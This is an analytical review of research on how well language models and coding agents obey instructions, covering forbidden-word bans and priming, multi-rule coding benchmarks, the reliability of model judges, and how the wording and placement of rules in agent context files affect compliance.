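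On average, the ban reduced how often the model said the word, although the study's subtitle is "Why Negative Constraints Backfire". The table implies that the ban cut the rate across all the prompts from at least 39% to about 23%. In the last row, the model said the word 44% of the time with the ban and would have said it at least 80% of the time without it.

### Where the forbidden word gets its score

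Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward network. Each position in the text has a list of numbers, which both parts update by adding their outputs to it.

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the "not" and the "Paris" in a ban can affect a later answer.

A feed-forward network processes the numbers at each position separately. Researchers think these networks hold many learned associations, such as the one between France and Paris.

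After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Since the final list is a sum of all the parts' outputs, each token's logit is a sum too. *Direct logit attribution* works out how much each part contributed:

contribution of a part = (its output, rescaled) · (the token's scoring vector)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The rescaling copies the model's final normalisation and holds it fixed, so the contributions add up exactly to the token's logit.

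Rana compared the prompts where the model obeyed with those where it failed, looking only at words with a P₀ of at least 0.8. In the last layer, the feed-forward network added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it failed. Attention subtracted 1.2 when the model obeyed and 0.8 when it failed. The last layer therefore raised the word's logit by about 3.2 more in failures, and 2.8 of that came from the feed-forward network. If the other candidates' logits stayed the same, a difference of 3.2 would make the odds of the forbidden word about 24 times as high. But those logits may also have changed, and an equal increase in every candidate's logit would leave the odds unchanged.

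Without the ban, the feed-forward network's contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. The difference arose only once the ban was in the prompt, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger habit in the network overpowered the ban. As Rana acknowledges, some difference had to exist by definition, because a failure is a case where the word scored high enough to come out, so the attribution adds only where in the model the difference is located.

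To test whether the late layers cause the outcome, Rana reran the prompt with the ban and, one layer at a time, replaced the numbers at the answer position with those from the run without the ban. The swap raised the forbidden word's probability where the model had obeyed, by 0.24 just before the last layer, but lowered it by up to 0.15 where the model had failed. This means that in the failures, the ban had made the word more active than it was without the ban.

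This second result probably overstates how common such failures are. Rana found that naming the word is the typical cause of failure when P₀ is low, and this test oversampled those cases. Rana drew equal numbers of prompts from the five rows of the table, so four fifths of the failures in the test had a P₀ below 0.8, compared with only 30% of failures in the full dataset.

### Three kinds of failed ban

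Under greedy decoding, the model used the forbidden word on 624 of the 2,500 prompts, or 25%. Rana sorted these failures by how the ban affected the word's probability. The shares in this table are Rana's results, but the probabilities are invented to fit Rana's thresholds.

| Effect of the ban | P₀ | P₁ | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the probability | 0.15 | 0.45 | 27.2% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not enough | 0.95 | 0.60 | 39.9% |
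| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 0.90 | 0.86 | 32.9% |

In the first example, the model would usually have produced a different word without the ban. The ban made the forbidden word the most probable answer, assuming no other word had a probability above 0.45. In the second example, the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.35, but it was still the most probable answer. In the third, the ban lowered the probability by only 0.04.

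The ban backfired only in the first kind of case. It also raised the word's probability in 12.8% of the prompts where the model obeyed, but not by enough to make the model use the word. Counting both groups, the ban raised the probability in about one prompt in six, including rises as small as from 0.001 to 0.002.

The first version of the study attributed 87.5% of failures to this *priming* because the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "do not". The corrected version also checked successes and found the same pattern in 92.6% of them, compared with 89.6% of failures. The pattern therefore doesn't explain why bans fail, and the 87.5% figure is no longer valid.

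### The white-bear studies

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (*Don't Think of the White Bear*, 2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on about 5,000 prompts. A typical prompt asked for text about farm animals, banned the word "sheep" and then added up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The researchers measured only how probable the banned word was as the next token, and didn't have the models generate any text.

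In most of the models, the banned word was more probable soon after the ban than after the longest filler. Mann and colleagues call this "rebound" and conclude that a ban makes models more likely to produce the word. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the ban was in the prompt in both cases. A word that has just appeared is often more likely to appear again, and this effect would fade with distance even if nobody had forbidden the word. The study included matching prompts without a ban, which could have settled the question, but the main results don't use them. According to the abstract, longer filler also strengthens the rebound, but in the study's own table the rebound had halved within the first quarter of the filler range for almost every combination of model and filler.

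Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect 17 concepts, such as white bears and knives, from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. At the last layer, the classifiers' average score for a concept, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.26 when the prompt didn't mention it, 0.85 when the prompt banned it and 0.87 when the prompt asked for it. These scores came from the positions of the concept's own words, so a high score is unsurprising when a ban names the concept.

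They also tried bans that only described the concept, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The score, measured across the whole text and averaged over all layers, was 0.14 with no mention, 0.55 with the described ban and 0.77 with a request to include the concept. A model can evidently identify a concept from its description, so leaving out the name doesn't keep the concept out.

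Ramnauth and Scassellati report that the model named the concept in 10.0% of answers when the prompt had no ban, and never when the prompt banned the concept, either by name or by description. But they removed answers that broke the ban before counting. Each condition should have had 408 answers, and 375 remained for the ban that named the concept and 380 for the one that described it. If all the missing answers were violations, the real rates were 8.1% and 6.9%. Neither is much lower than the rate with no ban, and the difference between them is far too small to show that avoiding the name helps.

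They also found that answers under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers without one (0.284 against 0.275 on a similarity score). A ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the score further, to 0.299, so the shift may come from having any ban in the prompt.

Two other studies found much weaker traces. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The word's trace was weaker when the models were told not to think about it than when they were told to, but it was often still above the normal level. Some of it remained at the final layer in the Claude 3 models, but in the newer Opus 4.1 it had faded by that layer. *internal state control is a general property of llms* repeated the test on 14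 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Under "don't think", the trace was close to normal, and the difference in trace between the two instructions showed no clear trend with model size.

The results differ mainly because the researchers measured in different places. The replication read the models' internal numbers only while the models were writing the sentence, but most of Ramnauth and Scassellati's measurements included the words of the ban itself. When Ramnauth and Scassellati measured only the last token, the concept was easy to detect in the first few layers and then faded. So a ban leaves a strong trace at its own words in the prompt, but usually a much weaker one where the model forms its answer.

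### Named bans that work

The game of Taboo is close to a direct test of whether naming forbidden words helps a model avoid them. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had models describe the words on 194 Italian Taboo cards. Players may not use a card's forbidden words or any word with the same root.

When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, 34.0% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules by chance, compared with 91.2% when it did. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, listing the words raised the figure from 24.7% to 72.2%, and it reached 97.4% when the model could reason before answering. If naming a word generally made models use it, these percentages should have fallen.

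The most likely reason these results differ from Rana's is that Taboo allows more good alternatives to the forbidden words. A player can still describe a word well in many ways without a few obvious terms. In Rana's task, the forbidden word is the right answer, so obeying means giving a worse one.

### Failures without naming

Strong habits can also make a model break an instruction that doesn't name the forbidden answer. In Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice test, the prompt didn't identify the right option, yet the smallest model usually chose the right option when told to pick a wrong one. When asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment, the same model still gave the true sentiment 94% to 98% of the time, counted in the same way and depending on the dataset. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 2% to 9% of the time.

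Larger models weren't always better. On a set of arithmetic problems that asked for twice the answer, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the undoubled answer 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

The wording of the instruction greatly affected how often some models failed. Farajidizaji and Raina used three wordings for each task and reported the average and standard deviation. For the 9-billion-parameter model on sentences from financial news, the average failure rate was 57.3% and the standard deviation was 47.5 points, so the model must have failed at most about 6% of the time with one wording and at least 85% with another. They don't report which wordings these were. Since none of the wordings singled out the forbidden label, something other than naming must have caused this difference.

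### What might carry over to code

All these experiments used single words or short answers in ordinary text, so applying them to `import` or `#` is an extrapolation.

The link between the strength of a habit and the rate of violations probably also holds for code. In Tang's programming tasks, models followed more than 99% of the rules that matched their default way of writing code, and compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that went against it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, found a related pattern in text. When a prompt redefined "doctor" to mean "forest", the word's usual association with "hospital" interfered with the new meaning. Stronger associations interfered more, except when the prompt redefined a word as its opposite. The late-layer pattern might also hold for code, since the same layers produce both code and text, but Rana didn't test this.

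The effect of naming should differ between imports and comments. "No imports" nearly repeats the token it forbids, `import`, while "no comments" doesn't contain `#` and so is already the kind of indirect rule Rana recommends. If naming matters, "never write `#`" should be harder to follow than "no comments".

Code also gives the model many chances to break a rule, whereas Rana's task gave it one. But a program still works without comments, so a ban on comments is more like Taboo than Rana's task. A ban on imports can resemble either, depending on whether the program needs an import.

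*An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) describes a real conversation in which a user pasted some code for PyQt5, a library for building windows and buttons, and added "do not repeat imports". The model wrote the import lines again, and it also left out an explanation that the user had required before any code. Priming could account for the repeated imports, but naming a thing can't explain why a model omits it. The model seems to have had a more general problem with following the user's rules.

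A better test would use an open model and Python tasks that need no imports. Each task would come with one of five additions to the prompt:

- nothing
- "Do not use import statements."
- "Use only Python's built-in functions."
- "My last question was about import statements."
- "Do not use lambda expressions."

At the start of each program, the researchers would record the model's probabilities for `import` and `from`, the two words that can begin an import line. They would then let the model finish each program and count how many contained an import.

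The fourth addition matters most because it names imports without forbidding them, a control Rana's study lacked. If naming primes the model, this sentence alone should make imports more common, and the third prompt should work better than the second. Priming should also increase the use of `import` more than `from`, since only `import` appears in the rule. If the model just had a general habit of starting files with imports, there would be no reason to expect that difference.

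### Whether to avoid naming the forbidden item

Rana advises people to avoid naming what they forbid, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris". The study didn't test this or any other rewording.

Even if rewording the rule as advised prevented every failure in which the ban had raised the word's probability, and caused no new ones, the model in Rana's study would still fail on 18% of prompts, down from 25%. That would be a useful improvement, but a vaguer rule can easily cause new failures. For example, "Do not mention any cities" also rules out Lyon, and "use only the standard library" still allows `import math`.

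The other evidence gives little support to the advice. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that bans describing what was forbidden worked about as well as bans naming it. Candussio and colleagues also tried steering Gemma's internal numbers away from the forbidden words without listing those words in the prompt. Only 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules, compared with 91.2% when the prompt listed the words. Steering differs from rewording, but the result suggests that the model needed the information in the list.

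For code, it therefore seems better to name the forbidden element plainly. It may also help to name a replacement, as the failed ban on `urllib` suggested. Wang's experiments on small models give this some indirect support, because making the familiar word less likely wasn't enough to restore the intended answer if that answer had been weakened too.

Rana also recommends filtering the output where mistakes would have serious consequences. This is good advice whether or not priming is real, and filtering is especially easy for code because a parser can find every import statement in a Python file and a tokenizer can find every comment.

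## How often models satisfy several coding rules at once

To measure how well models follow coding rules, researchers take an ordinary programming task, add rules about how the code must look or behave, and check the answer against each rule. A model can follow most individual rules and still rarely satisfy all of them at once. In a September 2026 test of coding agents, the best model followed 80% of its rules but followed all of them in only 13% of its turns.

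### One task and its score

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked to write a web service where people register with an email address and a password. The model's code runs, but it breaks two of the four rules the paper scores.

| Rule | What the code did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use the Python libraries FastAPI and Pydantic | Used both | Kept |
| Keep user input separate from database commands | Did so | Kept |
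| Reject badly formed emails and passwords under 12 characters | Accepted any text | Broken |
| Store only a scrambled version (a hash) of the password | Stored the password itself | Broken |

The code scores 50% per rule and zero for satisfying all the rules. These scores depend on how someone divides the request into rules. The user also wanted the new user's ID in the reply and a specific error for duplicate accounts, but the code provides neither. Counting those as two more rules would lower the per-rule score to 33%.

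A linter, a program that inspects code without running it, can check rules such as a maximum line length. Other rules, such as keeping the code readable, take judgement. For these, researchers usually give a second model the rule and the code and ask for a yes-or-no answer.

### Scores on four benchmarks

Gunnu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to help write rules for 1,000 Python tasks, about seven per task, and to judge every answer. *CODEALIGNBENCH* (Mehralian, Shar and colleagues, 2025) used only one rule per task, but its rules came from thirty working programmers, who compared pairs of correct solutions and wrote instructions that would turn the worse one into the better one.

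*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* has 1,526 tasks with one rule and 495 with two to four, in 14 programming languages. Linter-like programs check 16 of its 27 rule types, and GPT-4-Turbo judges the rest.

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in 100 long sessions. Each session starts with an agent context file, which holds a project's standing rules, and continues for about seven turns. The user keeps adding or replacing rules, and about 13 apply in an average turn.

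The table gives scores in per cent for the best model and for the median of all the models tested.

| Study | Rules at once | Best model | Best, per rule | Best, all rules | Median, per rule | Median, all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunnu and colleagues | about 7 | o3-mini | 96.7 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 43.4 |
| Mehralian and colleagues, Python | 1 | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | – | 66 | – |
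| The hierarchical benchmark | 1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0 | – | 60.9 | – |
| The same, data-structure rules | 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.9 | 20.6 | 39.2 | 14.5 |
| Wen and colleagues | about 13 | GLM-5.2 | 80.4 | 12.7 | 71.0 | 6.4 |

These rows aren't directly comparable. Versions of GPT-4o followed 92% of the rules in CIFE, 62% of the single rules in the hierarchical benchmark and 51% of the Python rules in CodeAlignBench. Since the model was much the same each time, most of the difference must come from the rules and how the researchers checked them.

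A program can follow every rule and still not work. In CIFE, o3-mini's code was both correct and fully compliant on 72.0% of tasks, and GPT-4o's on 47.9%.

Only Wen and colleagues tested models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 78.6% of its rules, and followed all of them in 8.7% of turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed fewer rules (71.0%) but had more turns in which it followed them all (11.1%), because it started well and then declined. It followed every rule in 28.1% of first and second turns and in no turn after the sixth.

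Every model got worse at following the rules as the sessions went on. GLM-5.2's per-rule compliance fell from 85.8% in the first two turns to 76.1% in the ninth and tenth. Results also depended on the harness. GLM-5.2 followed every rule in 12.7% of turns in Claude Code, but in only 6.7% in OpenCode.

### The arithmetic of six rules

Suppose a model follows each of six rules 90% of the time, and breaking one rule makes it no more or less likely to break another. The chance that it follows all six is

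0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If a model follows each of six rules 90% of the time and the violations are independent, it will break at least one rule in nearly half of its answers. If it never breaks two rules in the same answer, 60% of its answers will contain a violation. If all the violations fall in the same answers, only 10% will.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested how this works for code. Their benchmark StyleMBPP gives models 500 short Python exercises with between one and six style rules, and programs check every rule. When GPT-4o received each rule alone, it followed them at these rates:

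- include the MIT License notice: 100%
- indent with exactly two spaces: 100%
- give every function a docstring: 100%
- don't use `==` or `!=` to compare with `True`, `False` or `None`: 99.2%
- keep every line to 79 characters: 86.8%
- use variable names of at least three characters: 79.4%

Multiplying these rates gives 68%, which matches how often GPT-4o satisfied all six rules. For other models, a similar calculation gives a result far from the measured rate. The fourth column below is the third raised to the sixth power, which assumes that the rules are independent and equally difficult.

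| Model | One rule | Per rule, with six | Expected for all six | Actual for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 94% | 69% | 68% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 95% | 87% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 82% | 30% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 80% | 26% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 74% | 16% | 1% |

Almost all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures came from the rule limiting lines to 79 characters. It followed that rule 97% of the time when it was the only one, and 2% of the time when there were six. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%. Harada and colleagues describe this as a rule becoming harder to follow as the number of rules grows.

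A more specific explanation for line-length violations is the layout of the MIT License. One line of the notice is normally 78 characters long, and adding `# ` to make it a Python comment brings it to 80, one over the limit. A model that writes the notice as a comment with its usual line breaks will therefore always break the line-length rule.

A clash between the notice and the line limit would also explain Claude's result with five rules. Two of the six possible sets of five rules leave out one or the other, so a third of the sets have no clash, and Claude satisfied all five rules 29% of the time. This explanation is a guess, but checking which lines were too long would settle it. If it's right, Claude could handle six rules reasonably well but had a trained habit of laying out the notice in one particular way.

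Harada and colleagues also tested the independence assumption across six models. They predicted how often a model would follow all six rules by multiplying its rates for the individual rules. These predictions were off by 31 percentage points on average when the rates came from tests of each rule alone, but by only 1 point when they came from tests with all six rules together. So the rules made each other harder to follow, but when they were given together, violations of different rules were close to independent.

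In other benchmarks, violations cluster in the same answers, so multiplying the per-rule rates underestimates how often a model satisfies every rule. In CIFE, GPT-4o satisfied 92.4% of individual rules. If the rules were independent, it would satisfy seven at once about 58% of the time, but it satisfied all the rules in 65.6% of tasks. In the hierarchical benchmark, GPT-4o followed 42.4% of individual rules when given four data-structure rules. If these were independent too, it would follow all four 3% of the time, but it did so 18.8% of the time.

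The data-structure rules probably depend on one another. A program that should use a stack but doesn't will also break any rule about which stack operations to use. (The benchmark's abstract reports a fall from 54.5% to 18.8% as if it applied to models and rules in general, but it is GPT-4o's result for data structures alone.)

*ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark of general instructions, found a similar pattern. When the number of constraints rose from one to three, most models kept about a third of their pass rate, whether they were weak models starting at 16% or stronger ones starting at 41%. If meeting one constraint were independent of meeting the others, a model starting at 41% would keep about a sixth of its rate, and one starting at 16% would keep less than a thirtieth.

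### Which rules fail most, and whether habit is the reason

The hardest rules in CIFE concern security, privacy and optimization. Wen and colleagues found that agents almost always get file encodings and locations right, but struggle to meet exact quantities, coordinate several steps or keep names and programming style consistent across a project. One of the study's quantity rules requires exactly four comment lines in every file.

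Code quality has the lowest average score of any category in the hierarchical benchmark, at 33%. That average is misleading because two small models lowered it with scores of 5% and 2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67% on code quality and did worst on data structures, at 50.3%.

In CodeAlignBench, GPT-5 followed 90% of structural rules for Python, such as using a list comprehension, but only 55% of cosmetic ones. The cosmetic rules include removing unused imports and unnecessary comments, but Mehralian and colleagues don't report separate scores for these two.

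In some of the StyleMBPP results, models seem to fall back on common coding habits. Python programmers normally indent with four spaces, and the small models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 almost always failed the rule requiring two. GPT-4o did worst on the ban on very short variable names, and names like `i` and `n` are very common in public code. It had no trouble with docstrings, which models often write anyway. But GPT-4o also indented with two spaces every time it was asked to, so a capable model can drop even a very common convention.

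The other benchmarks can't show whether a model breaks a rule out of habit or because it is unable to follow it. A model may omit password hashing because most example code omits it, but it may fail to use a faster algorithm because it can't write one. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to run each task without the rule to find the model's default, then confirm that the model is able to follow the rule.

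Wen and colleagues told the model that wrote their rules to choose ones that agents would probably break if nobody mentioned them. This should have produced many rules that oppose agents' defaults, but it relied on a model's guess about what agents do. Mehralian and colleagues came closer to testing actual defaults, because they matched rules to code that models had already written. For example, they applied "Avoid recursion" only to recursive solutions. But their benchmark has no comparison group of rules that agree with the models' defaults, so Tang's finding that compliance fell by 9.3 points when rules opposed the default remains more direct evidence of how defaults affect compliance.

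### Rules before the code and rules after it

Mehralian and colleagues gave models each rule either with the original task or afterwards, with a finished solution to revise. Models did much better when revising. On Python tasks, GPT-5 rose from 74% to 90%, o3-mini from 70% to 93% and GPT-4o from 51% to 83%.

The same models could usually make the required change to existing code, so inability can't explain all the failures when the rule came with the task. This doesn't prove that habit was responsible, since solving a problem and following a rule at the same time may be harder than doing one after the other. Judging was also easier in the revision condition, because the judge had the code from before and after the change instead of only the final program. For example, it is easier to judge whether code follows "use more descriptive names" with the old names for comparison.

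Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by using linters and other programs as checkers. They gave models five rules, either all at once with the task or one at a time after a first solution. On programming-contest problems, GPT-5 satisfied all five rules 41.0% of the time in a single answer and 50.1% after successive revisions. Revising raised the average rate by about 8 points on these problems and by 3 to 4.5 points on more practical tasks. Some models did worse after revising, including Claude 4 Opus, which fell from 46.8% to 42.1% on the practical tasks.

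Revising also broke more working code. With five rules, models lost on average 5.8% of their original pass@1 on practical tasks when they received the rules at the start, and 9.3% when they received them one by one. (These rules are harder than average, because Zhong and colleagues removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without losing correctness.)

A related approach is to tell a model which rule it broke and let it try again. The hierarchical benchmark does this for up to four rounds. Each new prompt contains the original request, the previous code and the violated rule. The table shows the percentage of answers that satisfied their rules after each round.

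| Model | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.1 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

Claude eventually repaired 55% of its initial failures and GPT-4o 44%. The starting scores match those for single-rule tasks, so these repair rates are probably weak evidence of how well the models fix several violations at once. A model given six rules might break one while fixing a violation of another, as the loss of working code in Zhong and colleagues' experiment suggests.

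Part of the gain may come from having more attempts. The experiment had no condition in which a model tried again without being told what was wrong. Repeated attempts also give a faulty checker more chances to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly passed 10% of non-compliant programs, independently each time, 34% of them would pass within four tries even if the model never improved. That isn't enough to explain Claude's 55%, so the feedback very likely helped, but its true benefit could be much smaller than the gain in the table.

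Anyone using this method should rerun the program's tests after each repair, because the rule checker doesn't check whether the code still works.

### How reliable the judges are

Model judges can greatly overestimate how often answers follow every rule. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with exact checks on writing tasks, with rules that included letter and sentence counts. With five rules, the exact checks found full compliance in 57.4% of answers, while GPT-4o reported 81.5%. With more rules, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. Relying on a judge like this would hide most of the decline in compliance as rules are added. The test didn't involve code, but model judges should have similar trouble counting characters or comment lines there.

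Models that judge code have agreed more closely with people. For CIFE, agreement between GPT-4o-mini and human experts was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as the 0.84 between two experts. Mehralian and colleagues checked Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on 30 instructions and disagreed with four. That is 87% agreement, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be 70% or 95%.

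To check whether Claude favoured its own code, the researchers repeated the Java and JavaScript evaluations with GPT-5 as the judge. Claude did not consistently favour its own code, but it scored revised code 5 to 7 points higher than GPT-5 did, whichever model had written it. The advantage of giving a rule after the code remained when GPT-5 was the judge, but it shrank from 20–27 points to 14–20.

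Wen and colleagues report the highest agreement with people, about 92% for both their checking programs and their judge agents. That may still be too low for a score that passes a turn only if the agent followed every rule. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of the rules that an agent followed, a turn that follows all 13 rules has a 0.95¹³, or about 51%, chance of passing every check. Nearly half of such turns would therefore count as failures.

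The judge agents probably failed some rules that the model had followed, because their prompt required them to be as strict as possible and to fail any rule they couldn't verify. GLM-5.2's true share of perfect turns could therefore be well above 12.7%, although rules that the judges wrongly passed would offset some of this. The same 5% error would lower its score per rule by only about four points.

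## How the wording of a rule changes compliance

Most of the experiments so far gave each rule in a single wording, but wording can greatly affect compliance. In one 2026 test, a coding agent followed the same rule in 72% of sessions with one wording and 17% with another.

### One rule in four styles

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four styles of wording for a rule that required the marker comment `# @tracked` directly below the `def` line of each Python function the agent added or changed.

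- *Direct:* add the comment to "every Python function you add or modify".
- *Explained:* the direct sentence, followed by a reason, which was that an auditing system relies on the marker to find code that agents have changed.
- *Conditional:* "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment".
- *Prohibitive:* "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

The researchers took 86 tasks from ten repositories that already had an agent context file, and added one version of the rule as the file's last line. Four harness-model pairs attempted every task three times with each version, for a total of 4,128 sessions. A session complied only if every function the agent had added or changed carried the marker. The researchers left out 284 sessions in which the agent touched no Python function. The table gives the percentage of sessions that complied.

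| Harness and model | Direct | Explained | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The rule's wording had a significant effect in the first three pairs, and in each the conditional wording led to less compliance than the direct or explained wording. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never complied, whatever the wording.

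No wording style was best for every model. Adding a reason tripled gpt-oss-120b's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and made no difference for Opus 5. Nothing in the experiment explains these differences. The prohibitive wording led to significantly lower compliance than both the direct and explained wordings for Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, but not for Opus 5.

Scoring whole sessions makes the differences look larger than scoring individual functions would. If every session involved five functions and the agent marked each one independently, Sonnet 5's 71.6% and 17.3% would correspond to marking about 94% and 70% of functions. The gap would then be 23 points per function, compared with 54 points per session.

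### Whether "if" was the problem

Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition. That may be right, but the direct version of the rule contains the same condition, since an agent told to mark every function it modifies must also notice that it has modified one.

Another difference in wording fits the results at least as well. The direct and explained versions refer to "every Python function", while the conditional and prohibitive versions refer to "a Python function". An agent that marked one function but missed two others would have failed the session, and "every" makes clear that marking only some functions isn't enough. In all three pairs with a significant effect, both versions with "every" scored higher than both versions without it. A fifth version, "If you add or modify any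 Python functions, add the comment to every one of them", would help separate the two explanations.

Evidence from other rules also gives little reason to think that the word "if" lowers compliance. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on 256 rules in long coding sessions. The models followed 79.7% of conditional rules and 76.0% of plain commands and bans. The conditional rules were not rewordings of the others, so they may have been easier to follow. Still, if conditional wording greatly reduced compliance in general, the results would probably have shown it.

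### Limits of the four-style experiment

Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of their experiment. It used only one sentence for each style, so it can't separate the effect of a style from the effect of the particular words. It also tested only one rule. Finally, the ten repositories supplied many similar tasks, which may make the differences look more certain than they are.

The results are also hard to apply to unwanted comments and imports, because the rule required the agent to add a comment, while the usual complaint is about comments it should have left out. Even the prohibitive version, "Never modify a function without the comment", is a double negative that means "add the comment". Sonnet 5's poor results with that version are a reason to avoid double negatives, but they are almost no evidence of how well models follow "do not write comments".

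Agents also break the two kinds of rule in different ways. They break the marker rule by leaving out `# @tracked`, which no model writes by habit, whereas they break a ban on comments by adding the comments they would have written without the rule.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that rules that demand something or set a minimum are about as hard to follow as rules that forbid something or set a maximum. Models broke 23.8% of the first kind and 20.8% of the second. Whether a rule opposed a model's default behavior mattered more. The researchers identified many of these defaults by running the tasks without the rule. All 12 models followed rules that opposed a default less often, with compliance averaging 5.8 points below their overall rate. These rules make up about half of that overall rate, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is about twice as large, with compliance of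 roughly 72% against 84%.

(A model judge took part in 87% of the verdicts, and in an earlier audit its verdicts matched people's only 69% of the time. In the part that programs alone could check, the 5.8-point gap grew to 13 points.)

The scores on qwen-code are so low that the rule may not have reached the models at all. It evidently did reach gpt-oss-120b, at least in the explained version, because the model used the marker in a fifth of its sessions and could hardly have invented it. We can't tell whether the model, the harness or the combination caused the low scores, because the researchers ran these two models only on qwen-code and the Claude models only on Claude Code.

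### The length and layout of the file

Tsuchida and colleagues took their marker from McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), which varied almost everything about the configuration file except the wording. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule required `// @tracked` as the first line of every new or changed function, and gave a code-audit system as the reason. Without the rule, the marker appeared in none of 1,669 functions.

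The table shows how often Sonnet 4.6 included the marker, as a percentage of functions.

| What varied | Versions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position in a 250-line file | lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | one, two and four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

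None of these differences was statistically significant. McMillan's analysis found evidence against any effect of length or contradiction. For position and splitting, it could not rule out effects smaller than about six points. Results might also differ for files of several thousand lines.

The contradicting rule was a ban on comments: "Do not add non-documentation comments inside function bodies." Sonnet 4.6 added the marker just as often with this ban as without it. It may have treated the marker as a specific exception to a general rule, as many programmers would. McMillan counted only the marker, so we don't know whether the ban reduced other comments.

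The odds that the agent included the marker fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function it wrote in a session. At that rate, a 70% chance of compliance would drop to about 57% ten functions later. The decline tracked the number of functions more closely than the number of turns or the time elapsed.

That average combines very different tasks. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics page and by 4.5% when it reworked a sidebar, with no overall trend when it added a login system. The decline was also uneven. Half of the sessions with any omission had their first by the fourth function, but the agent still marked 55% of functions after that first omission. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data. Later functions also tended to differ in kind from earlier ones, so part of the decline may come from what the agent was writing rather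 than how much it had already written.

The task made more difference than anything in the file. Sonnet 4.6 marked 71.3% of functions when building the analytics page and 45.1% when reworking the sidebar, although both tasks involved about the same number of functions.

Rules can also reach an agent from places other than a project file. Huang and colleagues gave nine older models conflicting rules in different places and recorded which ones the models followed. The models followed rules in the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's first message), the project file and the user's request equally often. They tended to follow all three over rules in the descriptions of tools or of reusable procedures called skills. The test was small, with four pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models individually showed the full ordering.

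### Examples compared with directives

Users can show the model a sample of the code they want instead of describing it. *Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025) compared the two approaches on one task, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a command-line program that summarises data files. The system prompt contained two short functions in a concise style, written directives, both, or nothing. The directives included "Write the minimum code that works" and "No docstrings unless function purpose is non-obvious from the name and signature".

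Each version of the prompt produced 40 programs. Bohr then asked the model to improve each program's readability, maintainability and error handling.

| System prompt | Tokens in first program | Functions and classes with docstrings | Tokens added in revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 99.6% | 266 (10%) |
| Examples | 2,036 | 99.5% | 268 (13%) |
| Directives | 1,113 | 37.9% | 175 (16%) |
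| Both | 759 | 28.0% | 126 (17%) |

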